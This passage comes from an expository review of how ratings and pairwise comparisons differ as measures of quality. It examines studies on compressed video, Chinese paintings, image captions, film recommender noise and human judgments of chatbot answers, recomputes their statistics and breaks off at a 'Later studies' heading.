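Within each scene, the relationship was close to a straight line, but the slope differed between scenes. This is a weakness of the usual design, in which viewers compare only versions of the same scene. No chain of comparisons links the scenes, so each gets its own scale. Researchers can join the scales by giving every original a score of 0, but then errors build up with each step away from the original. Suppose viewers compare the original with light compression, light with medium, medium with heavy, and heavy with very heavy. If the estimated gap at each step has an independent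 error of 0.3, the error in the score is 0.3 for light compression and 0.6 for very heavy compression.

Zerman and his co-authors therefore had a third group compare videos of different scenes. The researchers asked which video had better quality "in terms of compression artifacts" so that viewers would not simply pick the nicer scene. Adding these comparisons put the scenes on a common scale, made the scores more precise and brought them closer to the ratings. A fourth group made a similar number of extra comparisons within scenes, which barely changed the scores (a correlation of 0.997 with the earlier ones), so more data alone does not explain the closer match with the ratings. The researchers suggest that raters compare across scenes without being asked to, because they judge each video against all the others they have seen.

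In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) fitted ratings and pairwise choices to a single set of scores. Their model gives each image one quality score. It treats a rating as quality plus the viewer's offset and error, and it models choices with Thurstone's Case V. When two images differ by one unit, 75% of viewers choose the better one, and two constants convert these units into rating points. The model cannot represent a reversal like the one with the music dictionaries, so a single set of scores would fit the data badly if such reversals were common.

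Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found enough support in existing and new datasets to assume a straight-line relationship between ratings and scores from pairwise comparisons, though an earlier study of video compression had found a very slight curve. For compressed images and video, the two methods therefore seem to measure nearly the same quantity in different units. Ratings were usually noisier, meaning that viewers confused images more often when rating them than when comparing them. In simulations with realistic judgment times, comparisons gave better estimates for the same effort. The size of the advantage varied between datasets, so the researchers recommend a pilot study before choosing a format.

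These results may not extend far beyond compression, where everyone on the panel knows roughly what an undamaged picture looks like and the damage differs mostly in severity. A painting has no undamaged original to compare it with, and experts can admire its colours while disliking its composition.

### Fifteen experts and 150 Chinese paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same paintings by both rating and pairwise comparison, which few studies have done. The set included 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. For each category, a separate panel of five specialists from fine-arts academies judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

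The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. They could look at reference paintings for the different score levels at any time, so they did not have to remember the scale. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category and could call a tie. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the scoring system from chess, and ranked the paintings by each expert's ratings as well. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of category and quality:

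| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half correlation | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Trios of good, medium and poor paintings separated correctly | 92% | 86% |
| Average match between one expert's order and the panel's | 79% | 69% |

Kendall's W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the exception was negligible.

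But the experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once and compared it with others about 24 times. As with essay marking, some of the advantage of comparisons may come from averaging more judgments. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took 7.

Zhao and colleagues state that control experiments with equal numbers of judgments confirm the advantage of comparisons, but neither appendix they cite contains such a test. One compares the formats pair by pair, and the other varies the number of experts but never reduces the comparisons to the number of ratings. In the second appendix, one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's ranking from comparisons, and three experts' ratings had one of 0.91 with the full panel's ranking from ratings. For each quality, one expert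 made 612 comparisons and three experts made 150 ratings, so ratings did better with about a quarter as many judgments. This isn't a clean test either, because three experts make up most of the panel they are checked against.

The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives rough estimates of reliability for five experts, 0.93 for comparisons and 0.89 for ratings. Nine experts' ratings would reach 0.93. At the speeds in the study, those ratings would take about 4 hours per category, while the five experts' comparisons took 36 hours. Comparisons make sense if only five suitable experts exist, but if four more can be recruited, ratings take far less time.

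### Two ways to count unanimous answers

The pair-by-pair test is closer to a fair one, because it sets a single comparison against the two ratings of the same paintings. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs. They also reported agreement on the original ratings:

| | Comparisons | Ratings converted to choices | Original ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
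| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% | 5.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% | 23.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 | – |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two judges. Experts seem to agree seven times as often when they compare paintings if we compare 42.4% with 5.7%, but only one and a half times as often if we compare it with 28.7%.

The larger ratio is misleading for two reasons. Five experts answering at random would all agree on 1.2% of pairs, which have three possible answers, but on only 0.16% of paintings, which have five possible scores. Unanimous scores also require experts to be equally strict, which these experts were not. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. Converting the ratings gives both formats the same three possible answers and removes differences in strictness, so only the first two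 columns are comparable. Zhao and colleagues also treat that comparison as the strict one.

The remaining advantage of comparisons is modest, and ties probably account for some of it. When an expert sorts 50 paintings into five scores, at least 18% of the pairs have to tie, and an expert who mostly uses 1s and 5s ties about a third of them. Some experts never called a tie when comparing paintings. Kendall's τ, which usually includes an adjustment for ties, was almost the same in both formats, averaging 0.552 between two experts' comparison rankings and 0.532 between their rating rankings. A scale with more than five points might have removed much of the advantage.

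The order of the tasks also favoured comparisons. Every expert rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they started comparing. The researchers acknowledge that the two days between tasks may not have been enough to remove this effect.

Comparisons tended to have a larger advantage over ratings for overall quality and artistic conception than for colour. But in Shah and colleagues' tasks, comparisons helped most with simple judgments, such as the size of a circle. The difference may arise because raters have to combine several qualities into one overall score.

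Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because comparisons within a category can't show whether a landscape is better than a figure painting. They used a few paintings in each category whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the scale, and used the comparisons to determine the order. They did this with two statistical models, whose scores differed by an average of 0.16 on the five-point scale with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. The orders were nearly identical with or without the fixed points.

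### Easy pairs and image captions

All the painting comparisons used the same pairs as the converted ratings, so neither format had easier pairs than the other. A small study of image captions shows what can happen otherwise. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people do three tasks with ten questions each. They rated how well a caption described its image, chose which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and chose the better of two captions for one image. The researchers took the pairs from a dataset with known average ratings from 1 to 5, so the difficulty of each pair is known:

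| | Average gap in quality | Average kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between different images | 2.57 | 0.85 |
| Choices between captions of one image | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Ratings converted to choices | 1.39 | 0.69 |

A typical question in the first row asked people to choose between a caption with an average rating of 5 and one with 2.75. Choices lead by 0.16 when the first row is compared with the third. The second row's gaps are closer to those in the third, and comparing these two rows reduces the lead to 0.09. Minni and colleagues also attribute the first row's high agreement partly to its large gaps.

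Even the smaller lead is uncertain because there were so few people and questions. All the disagreement about different images came from one person's answers to two questions, and without that person kappa would have been 1. A single odd rating also distorts the results more than a single odd choice. If most people give one of ten captions a 1 or 2 and someone gives it a 5, that rating can affect nine of the 45 converted pairs, or 20%, while one odd choice affects 10% of the choices.

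### When ratings can replace comparisons

Some projects have too many images for comparisons to be practical. For *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) wanted human scores for 14,000 images from software that enlarges low-resolution pictures and generates the missing detail. They ran a pilot with five enlarged versions of each of ten photographs to check whether ratings could replace comparisons. People chose between versions of the same photograph, rated each version alone, or rated it beside the original. Each pair or image received at least 20 judgments.

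For each photograph, the researchers fitted a curve that turned the average ratings x into Bradley–Terry scores z from the choices:

z = a·x^b + c

Ratings of images seen alone agreed better with people's pairwise choices than ratings of images seen beside the original. Raters who saw the original may also have judged how faithful the new detail was, whereas people choosing between two versions could go by appearance alone.

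The fit is a lenient test because the curve has three adjustable numbers and only five points to fit, so it can come close to the choices whenever the two formats give roughly the same order. Each photograph also had its own curve, so the pilot could show that ratings ordered the versions of one photograph much as choices did, but not that a rating of 4 meant the same quality for a face as for a landscape. The choices and ratings also came from different crowdsourcing platforms, so differences between the two groups of people may have affected the fit. Kukuzei and colleagues warn that the pilot is too small to show that the formats are equivalent in general.

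Ratings were still a reasonable choice for this project. Five versions of a photograph make 10 pairs to compare, but 14 versions make 91. Comparing only versions of the same photograph would also have produced thousands of separate scales, a problem Zerman and colleagues solved by adding comparisons across scenes. Each image's score in the final dataset is the average of at least 13 ratings, which removes much of the noise in a single rating. In the pilot, averages of 13 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.983 with averages of 20, and averages of 10 did just as well.

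The case for ratings is weaker when viewers must decide between two versions that look nearly the same, because differences between photographs don't matter and there is only one pair to judge. In a study by Mantiuk and colleagues, viewers needed less than half as many repeats to tell medium compression from heavy when they chose between two images as when they rated images one at a time.

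## Repeated ratings in recommender systems

Averaging a panel's scores for a photograph removes much of each viewer's inconsistency. A film recommender can't do this, because it must predict one person's opinion and usually has only one rating from that person for each film. People often give a different number when they rate a film again, as they do with sentiment words. Researchers call this natural noise, and it corresponds to the momentary error in the earlier model of offsets and errors.

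*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early recommender that ran by email. Users rated films from 1 to 10, and the software suggested other films that people with similar tastes had liked. The researchers asked 100 users to rate the same list again six weeks after joining. Only 22 did, and three of those had evidently copied their first answers. For the other 19, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.83.

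This is a rough figure from a few volunteers, who were probably keener than most. A correlation also does not show any shift that affects every film equally.

Hill and colleagues used the correlation of 0.83 between repeated ratings to estimate the upper limit on any recommender's accuracy. If a rating is a stable opinion plus random error, this correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the opinion. A perfect recommender would predict the opinion exactly but not the error, so its predictions would correlate with single ratings at the square root of that share, or 0.91. The predictions of their best method correlated with users' ratings at 0.62, and the ratings of two well-known film critics correlated with them at 0.22.

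### What changes when people rate again

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether a recommender can influence the ratings it collects. In one experiment, users re-rated films while the screen showed a predicted rating. Their ratings tended to move towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, though users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. Changing the rating scale had little effect on users' consistency.

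A site that shows predictions next to the rating buttons can therefore make its predictions look more accurate. It can also make ratings look more stable if it shows the same prediction both times. Hiding the prediction while people rate may not be enough. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) reports earlier research which found that seeing a recommendation can distort the rating a person gives afterwards.

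Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver ran a more detailed test in *I Like It… I Like It Not* (2009). They had 118 people rate 100 films from one to five stars on three occasions. The root-mean-square difference between two sets of ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars, depending on the occasions compared and the method of calculation. People were most consistent at the ends of the scale and least consistent around two and three stars.

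The limits of the rating scale could produce this pattern even if people are no surer about films they love or hate. Suppose a viewer's impression of every film varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, and the viewer rounds it to the nearest whole star. A film whose true score is 3 gets the same rating twice 37% of the time, because the rating can move up or down. A film whose true score is 5 gets the same rating twice 63% of the time, because any impression above 5 still becomes a 5.

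### The magic barrier

By 2004, new recommendation methods had stopped improving much on old ones. In *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004), Herlocker and co-authors speculated that the field was nearing a "magic barrier", where natural variability in people's ratings would keep predictions from getting much more accurate.

Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, give a derivation. Suppose user u could rate film i many times. Each rating would be

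r = μ + ε

where μ is the user's average rating of that film and ε is an error that averages zero. If a recommender predicts f, its average squared error for that user and film is

E[(f − r)²] = (f − μ)² + Var(ε)

The cross term, −2(f − μ)ε, averages zero because the recommender makes its prediction without knowing the error. The first term on the right can't be negative, so even a recommender that knows every μ still has an average squared error of Var(ε). Averaging over all users and films and taking the square root gives the barrier:

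root-mean-square error (RMSE) ≥ √(average of Var(ε))

For example, three users might each rate the same film four times:

| | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Leo | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Sara | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |

The average variance is 0.42, so the barrier is 0.65 stars. A recommender that predicts 4 for Mia, 3.5 for Leo and 3 for Sara reaches that barrier and can't do any better. One that is half a star too high for everyone has an RMSE of √(0.42 + 0.25), or 0.82. Halving that overestimate to a quarter of a star would only lower the RMSE to 0.69, so improvements look small near the barrier. The barrier is an average across users. A recommender could predict Mia's ratings perfectly, but Sara's would always be one star away from the best prediction.

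The barrier applies only to predictions based on the user and the film. In experiments on tones and lengths, people's answers also depended on the previous item. If film ratings depend on the previous film, a recommender that uses what the user has just rated could predict part of the "noise" and legitimately have an error below the barrier. Said and Bellogín therefore go too far when they argue that a recommender with an error below the barrier is probably fitting noise.

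### Estimating the barrier from two ratings

*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012), by Alan Said and co-authors, describes a study on Moviepilot, a German site where users rate films from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In spring 2011, 306 users each gave at least 20 new opinions on films they had already rated, for a total of 6,299. The researchers paired each new opinion with the old rating to estimate the noise.

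With only two ratings per film, the result depends heavily on the formula. Said and Bellogín take the average of the two ratings, square each rating's distance from it and divide the total by two. This is too low, because the average of two ratings lies closer to them than the user's long-run average does. The usual correction is to divide by one instead. Bellogín, Said and de Vries (2014), in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, use the difference between the two ratings as the error, which is too high because both ratings contain noise. If every user's two ratings differed by 2 points, the three calculations would give:

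| Method | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average, divided by two ratings | 1.0 |
| Distance from the average, corrected | 1.4 |
| Difference between the two ratings | 2.0 |

Published barriers that use different formulas can therefore differ by a factor of two even if users are equally consistent.

The same correction makes Netflix's recommender seem further from the barrier. In the 2000s, it had an RMSE of 0.9525 stars, and the company offered a prize for reducing this by 10%, to 0.8572. That target is close to 0.8156, the largest difference that Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver found between two sets of ratings, but this difference includes the noise of both sets. Dividing it by √2 gives a barrier of about 0.58, so a recommender that just met the target would still have had an error of about 0.63 after removing the noise in the ratings. The barrier could be higher for Netflix, because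 its customers may have been less consistent than the volunteers.

Moviepilot probably had even more room for improvement. Bellogín and colleagues tested a standard method on its ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and found an RMSE of 23.1. If noise alone produced that error, two ratings of the same film by the same user would typically differ by about 33 points, a third of the scale. The largest typical difference in Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver's study was about a fifth of the scale.

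### Consistent users and cautious users

Asking people to rate everything twice is impractical, so Said and Bellogín tried to identify inconsistent users from their ordinary ratings. They measured how much each user's ratings varied within a category, such as horror films. Users with more varied ratings tended to have higher personal barriers, with correlations of about 0.4 in size. When Bellogín and colleagues split Moviepilot's users by this kind of measure, the standard method had an RMSE of 20.1 for the half whose ratings varied less and 26.3 for the other half.

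The categories may not matter much, since Bellogín and colleagues got a correlation of magnitude 0.43 from the overall spread of a user's ratings alone. Someone who gives every film a 7 or an 8 can never be more than a point out when rating again, and a recommender can predict those ratings fairly well without learning anything about the person's taste. Someone who uses the whole scale has a higher barrier in points, but may put films in the same order every time. The magic barrier is useful for judging an RMSE, but a poor measure of how reliably people prefer one film to another.

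### Noise or a change of taste

A person who gives a film a 5 in January and a 3 in June may have rated it carelessly one of those times, or may like it less now. No statistical method can distinguish these explanations with only one rating from each date, because the difference between the ratings combines any real change in opinion with the errors in both.

More occasions help, because noise should be the same after any interval while changes of taste should build up. If σ² is the variance of the noise and C(t) is the average squared change in taste after time t, then

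average squared difference = 2σ² + C(t)

Suppose the average squared difference between a user's two ratings of the same item is 0.5 after one day and 0.8 after six weeks. If nobody's taste changes in a day, the variance of the noise is 0.25, and changes in taste over the longer interval account for the increase of 0.3 in the squared difference. Hill and colleagues had only the six-week interval, so some of what they treated as noise could have been change in taste. The same could be true of the Moviepilot study, because some users may have given their first ratings long before the survey.

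The calculation assumes that people judge the film afresh each time. Someone who remembers giving it a 4 yesterday may repeat the number, which makes the noise look smaller after a day and the later change look larger. Waiting longer reduces this problem but allows more time for taste to change. A generous mood can also raise all the ratings a person gives on one day. Researchers can spot this if all the ratings shift together, and they can remove it by subtracting the person's average for that day, but this also hides any real change in how much the person likes films overall. Researchers can't detect an influence by repeating the ratings if it was present every time, such as the same predicted rating on the screen.

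### Comparisons repeated after fifteen days

Comparisons might be more stable than ratings because a good mood shouldn't affect which of two films someone prefers. Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011) reported in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* that comparisons were almost 20% more stable over time. A companion paper, *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons*, describes several studies in which more than 200 people in total rated or compared films and television series, with a fifteen-day interval for the stability test. People found comparisons easier but felt that ratings gave them more control.

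The companion paper gives the 20% figure without the scoring rule, and the rule could easily create a difference of that size. Take the viewer whose impressions vary by 0.7 stars, and suppose the true scores of two films are 3 and 4. The viewer calls them equal if they seem less than half a star apart. The chance of getting the same answer on two occasions is then:

| Answer | Same both times |
|---|---|
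| Star rating of one film | 38% |
| Two star ratings, converted to a winner or a tie | 53% |
| Comparison with an "equal" option | 54% |
| Comparison without an "equal" option | 74% |

Comparisons with an "equal" option look over 40% more stable than star ratings, although the noise in each impression is the same. The advantage almost disappears once the ratings are converted into a winner or a tie for each pair of films. A fair test would convert the ratings from both occasions this way, for the same pairs of films, and give the same people both tasks in a random order. Without such a test, the 20% figure is weak evidence that people are more consistent when they compare.

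When people preferred one film to another in a pairwise comparison, they also rated it higher 92.5% of the time. But when they called two films equal, they gave both the same rating only 42.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks in three levels of quality will use a five-point scale inconsistently, giving neighbouring scores to films they like equally. People's comparisons produced between three and nine levels, with a median of five.

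Comparisons also sometimes contradicted each other. A person might prefer *Shrek* to *Aladdin*, *Aladdin* to *WALL-E* and *WALL-E* to *Shrek*. In one experiment, fewer than half of users produced such a cycle in a three-minute session, and most who did produced only one or two. Most cycles included an "equal" answer, so many may come from small differences that add up, as can happen when a threshold decides which translations are tied.

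### Getting more from each question

Recommenders need a lot of data from each person, and collecting it through comparisons takes many questions. Hill and colleagues' users rated 183 films on average. Those films form 16,653 pairs, and even the most efficient sorting method would need more than 1,100 choices to rank them all. Jones and colleagues suggest asking only about pairs whose order is still uncertain. Another option is to use the extra questions to collect repeated ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate It Again*, proposed using these to reduce noise before training a recommender. If the errors are independent, averaging two ratings of a film halves the variance of the noise.

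But a more accurate recommender is not necessarily more useful. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* objects that research on noise focuses on accuracy against stored ratings, which doesn't show how well recommendations suit each person.

Some newer methods use both formats. *Integrating Ratings and Pairwise Preferences in Recommender Systems* reports that methods using comparisons collected in a film recommender ranked films better than existing algorithms. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) fit one set of scores to both ratings and comparisons and show that the combination can do better than either format alone. A film recommender could, for example, collect quick ratings of every film and use comparisons only for films with nearly equal scores.

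Feng et al. (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, try to make each comparison easier and more informative. People see two pairs, say which pair is easier to tell apart, and then pick the better item in that pair only. They skip the harder choice, where noise is most likely to decide the answer. Saying which pair is easier also gives information about the size of the gaps between items, which an ordinary comparison does not. The method did well in tests that included standard reinforcement learning control tasks. With films or long chatbot answers, people would have to consider up to four items before making a single choice.

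## Language model answers rated and compared by people

In the best-known test of the two formats on chatbot answers, ratings and comparisons agreed on only about two pairs in five. Bansal and colleagues collected 5,200 instructions, mostly questions and short writing tasks, and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, write five answers to each. The answers averaged a little under 50 words. Judges either rated a single answer from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two answers to the same instruction. The comparison form included an "equal" option, with instructions to use it sparingly. Judges in both formats were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own opinion.

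Online workers judged 500 pairs in both formats, and the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. The results for people were:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
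| Ratings: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons gave the same result in 40.6% of cases (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2), so they disagreed in 59.4%. The paper's introduction lists disagreement rates of 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables show the reverse.

### Reversals and tie mismatches

A disagreement can be a reversal, where the formats name opposite winners, or a tie mismatch, where one format names a winner and the other calls the answers equal. Bansal and colleagues' paper doesn't separate the two, but simple arithmetic on its tables does:

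| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie mismatch | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Reversals among pairs where both formats name a winner | 34% | 38% |
| Cohen's kappa between formats | 0.11 | 0.06 |

For people, the reversals are 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2% of all cases. Both formats named a winner in 41.5% of cases, and 14.2/41.5 is 34%. Random choices would have produced 50%. Kappa uses the totals in the first table:

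chance agreement = 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33

κ = (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.11

About three quarters of the disagreements are therefore tie mismatches, which are much less serious than reversals. But kappa is close to zero, so the formats agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

GPT-3.5's many ties came partly from how its comparisons were collected. Its instructions for comparisons didn't include a tie as an option. To reduce any bias from the order of the answers, the researchers asked it about each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. When rating answers, GPT-3.5 gave most of them a 5 or a 6, so 57% of pairs had equal ratings.

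### Noise within each format

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), about the same as the agreement among people making comparisons.

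Neither figure is impressive, because someone who answered "equal" every time would score about 65%, getting full credit on the 30.9% of pairs that the majority called equal and half credit on the rest.

This doesn't prove that the formats measure the same thing. The 63.1% comes from comparing the combined answers of two groups of three people, which should be steadier than one person's answers. If the formats differed only by noise, it should therefore have been higher than 62.7%. It is hard to say how much higher without a second set of judgments in the same format.

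The ratings were noisy. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others' ratings by 1.08 points on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.2 points for a single rating and about 1 point for the gap between two three-person averages, so two equally good answers would often get averages a point apart.

A small difference in ratings and a single vote can be enough to produce a reversal. In one of the paper's examples, three people gave one answer 6, 7 and 5, and the other answer got 7, 6 and 7, so the averages were 6 and 6.67. Those who compared the answers preferred the first by two votes to one. If one of the two who preferred the first answer had chosen the second, there would have been no reversal.

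In this experiment, different people gave the ratings and the choices. According to an appendix, 26 workers took part, 13 for each format. The disagreement between human ratings and choices therefore includes differences in taste between the two groups, as well as any effect of the format. Later papers differ on who made the judgments. Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that ratings and choices disagree even when they come from the same annotators, which is true only for GPT-3.5.

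Another appendix describes a third format, in which people saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different winner than the separate ratings did. The two sets of ratings differed this much even though neither format asked people to choose between answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together, as Hsee's students did with dictionaries. But noise could also produce this result, and the experiment didn't test for that by having new people repeat the separate ratings.

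Bansal and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which three of the four people they used. The disagreement rate barely changed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. This shows that the rate is stable, but two sets of random answers would also disagree at a stable rate.

The disagreements also tended to involve answers with closer ratings, where noise matters most. When both formats produced a winner, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points if they agreed and 1.28 if they didn't. *Compare without Despair* (2024) similarly found that people's comparisons are more consistent when the two models' outputs are easier to tell apart. Bansal and colleagues made the task harder by taking both answers in every pair from the same model.

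### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which removed the differences between groups. They took 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset, half concerned with helpfulness and half with harmlessness. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the pairs in a new order, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better answer was a little or much better. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

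Agreement between students was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included the size of the preference. The ratings figure covers answers to different questions, which may vary more in quality than two answers to one question, so it is fairer to convert the ratings into winners and ties:

| | Two people, both rating | Two people, both comparing | One person, rating and comparing |
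|---|---|---|---|
| Same result | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Tie mismatch | 32% | 22% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Comparisons produced more exact matches than ratings but also more opposite winners, and the kappas were nearly equal. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier to make or less ambiguous.

In the full data, agreement between formats was stronger than agreement within them. They also write that it was weaker, but this holds only after they remove items on which the two students differed by three points or more. Removing these items raises the kappa for two people using the same format to more than 0.6 almost by definition, but has much less effect on whether one person's ratings match their own comparisons.

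The data also allow a rough estimate of what happens when both the person and the format change. Each pair has four judgments, two from ratings and two from comparisons, which can be matched up in six ways. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, which should be close to the average of the six weighted kappas. The table supplies four of them (0.38, 0.40 and 0.50 twice), so the other two, between different people using different formats, should average about 0.31:

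| | Same format | Different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | not measured | 0.50 |
| Different people | 0.38 to 0.40 | about 0.31 |

Changing the person reduced agreement more than changing the format did. The format still seems to have had some effect, since different people agreed less when they also used different formats.

There is no figure for how often the students would have matched their own answers in the same format, but other studies suggest that the match would have been far from perfect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of language model answers after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The students who judged translations for Kreutzer and colleagues had self-agreement of only 0.40 to 0.51. A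 kappa of 0.50 between formats may therefore not be much lower than the same students would have reached by doing one task twice.

An unstable choice can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and they call this a weak preference that can be worth training on. That annotator would give the same answer in two independent contexts only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish weak preferences from answers by people who have no preference, and from choices that depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first.

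### Are different answers hard to judge in each format?

Dsouza and Kovatchev also examined items they call ambiguous, on which two students differed by at least three points. These were 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous in both formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the answers being judged.

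With only two students per item, however, a large disagreement is partly due to chance. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are hard and have a 40% chance of producing a large disagreement, while the rest have a 5% chance. About 12% of pairs would then be ambiguous in any one round. If two new students repeated the task in the same format, only 28% of the ambiguous pairs would be ambiguous again. An overlap of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that different items are hard in each format. Showing this would require more students per item, or a repeat of each task.

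### Why the two studies differ

Ratings and pairwise comparisons gave the same result for 60% of pairs in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study and 41% in Bansal and colleagues'. Most of that gap comes from pairs that tied in one format but not the other, which made up 28% of pairs in the first study and 45% in the second. The two formats named opposite winners for 12% and 14% of all pairs. But Bansal and colleagues' data had fewer pairs in which both formats named a winner, and the winners differed in 34% of those. For the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, that share was roughly 18% if their ratings tied about as often as their comparisons, which tied 20% of the time.

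Their kappas should also be compared on the same basis. Bansal and colleagues' 0.11 is unweighted, and the weighted kappa for their table is about 0.20. That is most fairly compared with the estimated 0.31 for different students using different formats, rather than the 0.50 for the same student.

The answers being judged probably explain much of the remaining gap. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments, which should have reduced the noise, but about 80% of the Alpaca answers received ratings above 4 out of 7, and many got a 7, which left little room to separate them. The students spread their ratings more evenly over the scale and called one answer much better than the other in 36% of comparisons. The students' training may also have helped.

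### Density, accuracy and personal taste

In the published abstract, Bansal and colleagues offer an explanation other than noise: people rate denser answers higher but prefer the more accurate one when they compare two.

The evidence comes from people who explained their judgments of 100 answers to 50 instructions. Again, the people who rated the answers were not the people who compared them. The paper includes six examples, three of which have conflicting results, and doesn't report how often density or accuracy came up.

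Two of the three conflicts point the other way. In the first, the instruction asked for a question with a blank in it, and neither answer followed it properly. People who compared the answers preferred the longer one by two votes to one, and one of them called the shorter answer boring. Raters gave the longer answer a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mostly because the longer one broke more rules. In the second, the task was to explain what the *Age of Empires* games are. All three people who compared the answers chose the more detailed one, but its average rating was lower, partly because it copied the source text and stopped mid-sentence. The third conflict, with average ratings of 6 and 6.67, has little to do with density.

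Measurements of length don't support the claim either. The answers people chose and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, with almost the same number of different words. Ratings also didn't rise steadily with length. Length is only a rough measure of density, and these answers were all short, but if raters strongly preferred denser answers, these measurements would probably have shown some sign of it.

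The explanation could still be right, but three examples are too few to test it. A test would require many pairs in which one answer is denser and the other more accurate.

There is better evidence about why people disagree with each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two datasets: MultiPref, where people compare answers, and HelpSteer2, where they rate them. They assigned causes to 50 disagreements from each, allowing more than one cause per disagreement:

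| Cause | MultiPref (comparisons) | HelpSteer2 (ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The leading cause of disagreement is the same in both datasets. Most disagreements reflect personal taste or an unclear request rather than careless judging. The datasets use different requests and people, so small gaps between the columns mean little. There is no sign here that raters care about detail while comparers care about accuracy.

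If tastes differ this much, a large part of the apparent noise between Bansal and colleagues' two groups may have been stable disagreement between people. Averaging judgments from more people would make the result steadier but would not reduce that disagreement.

### Later studies

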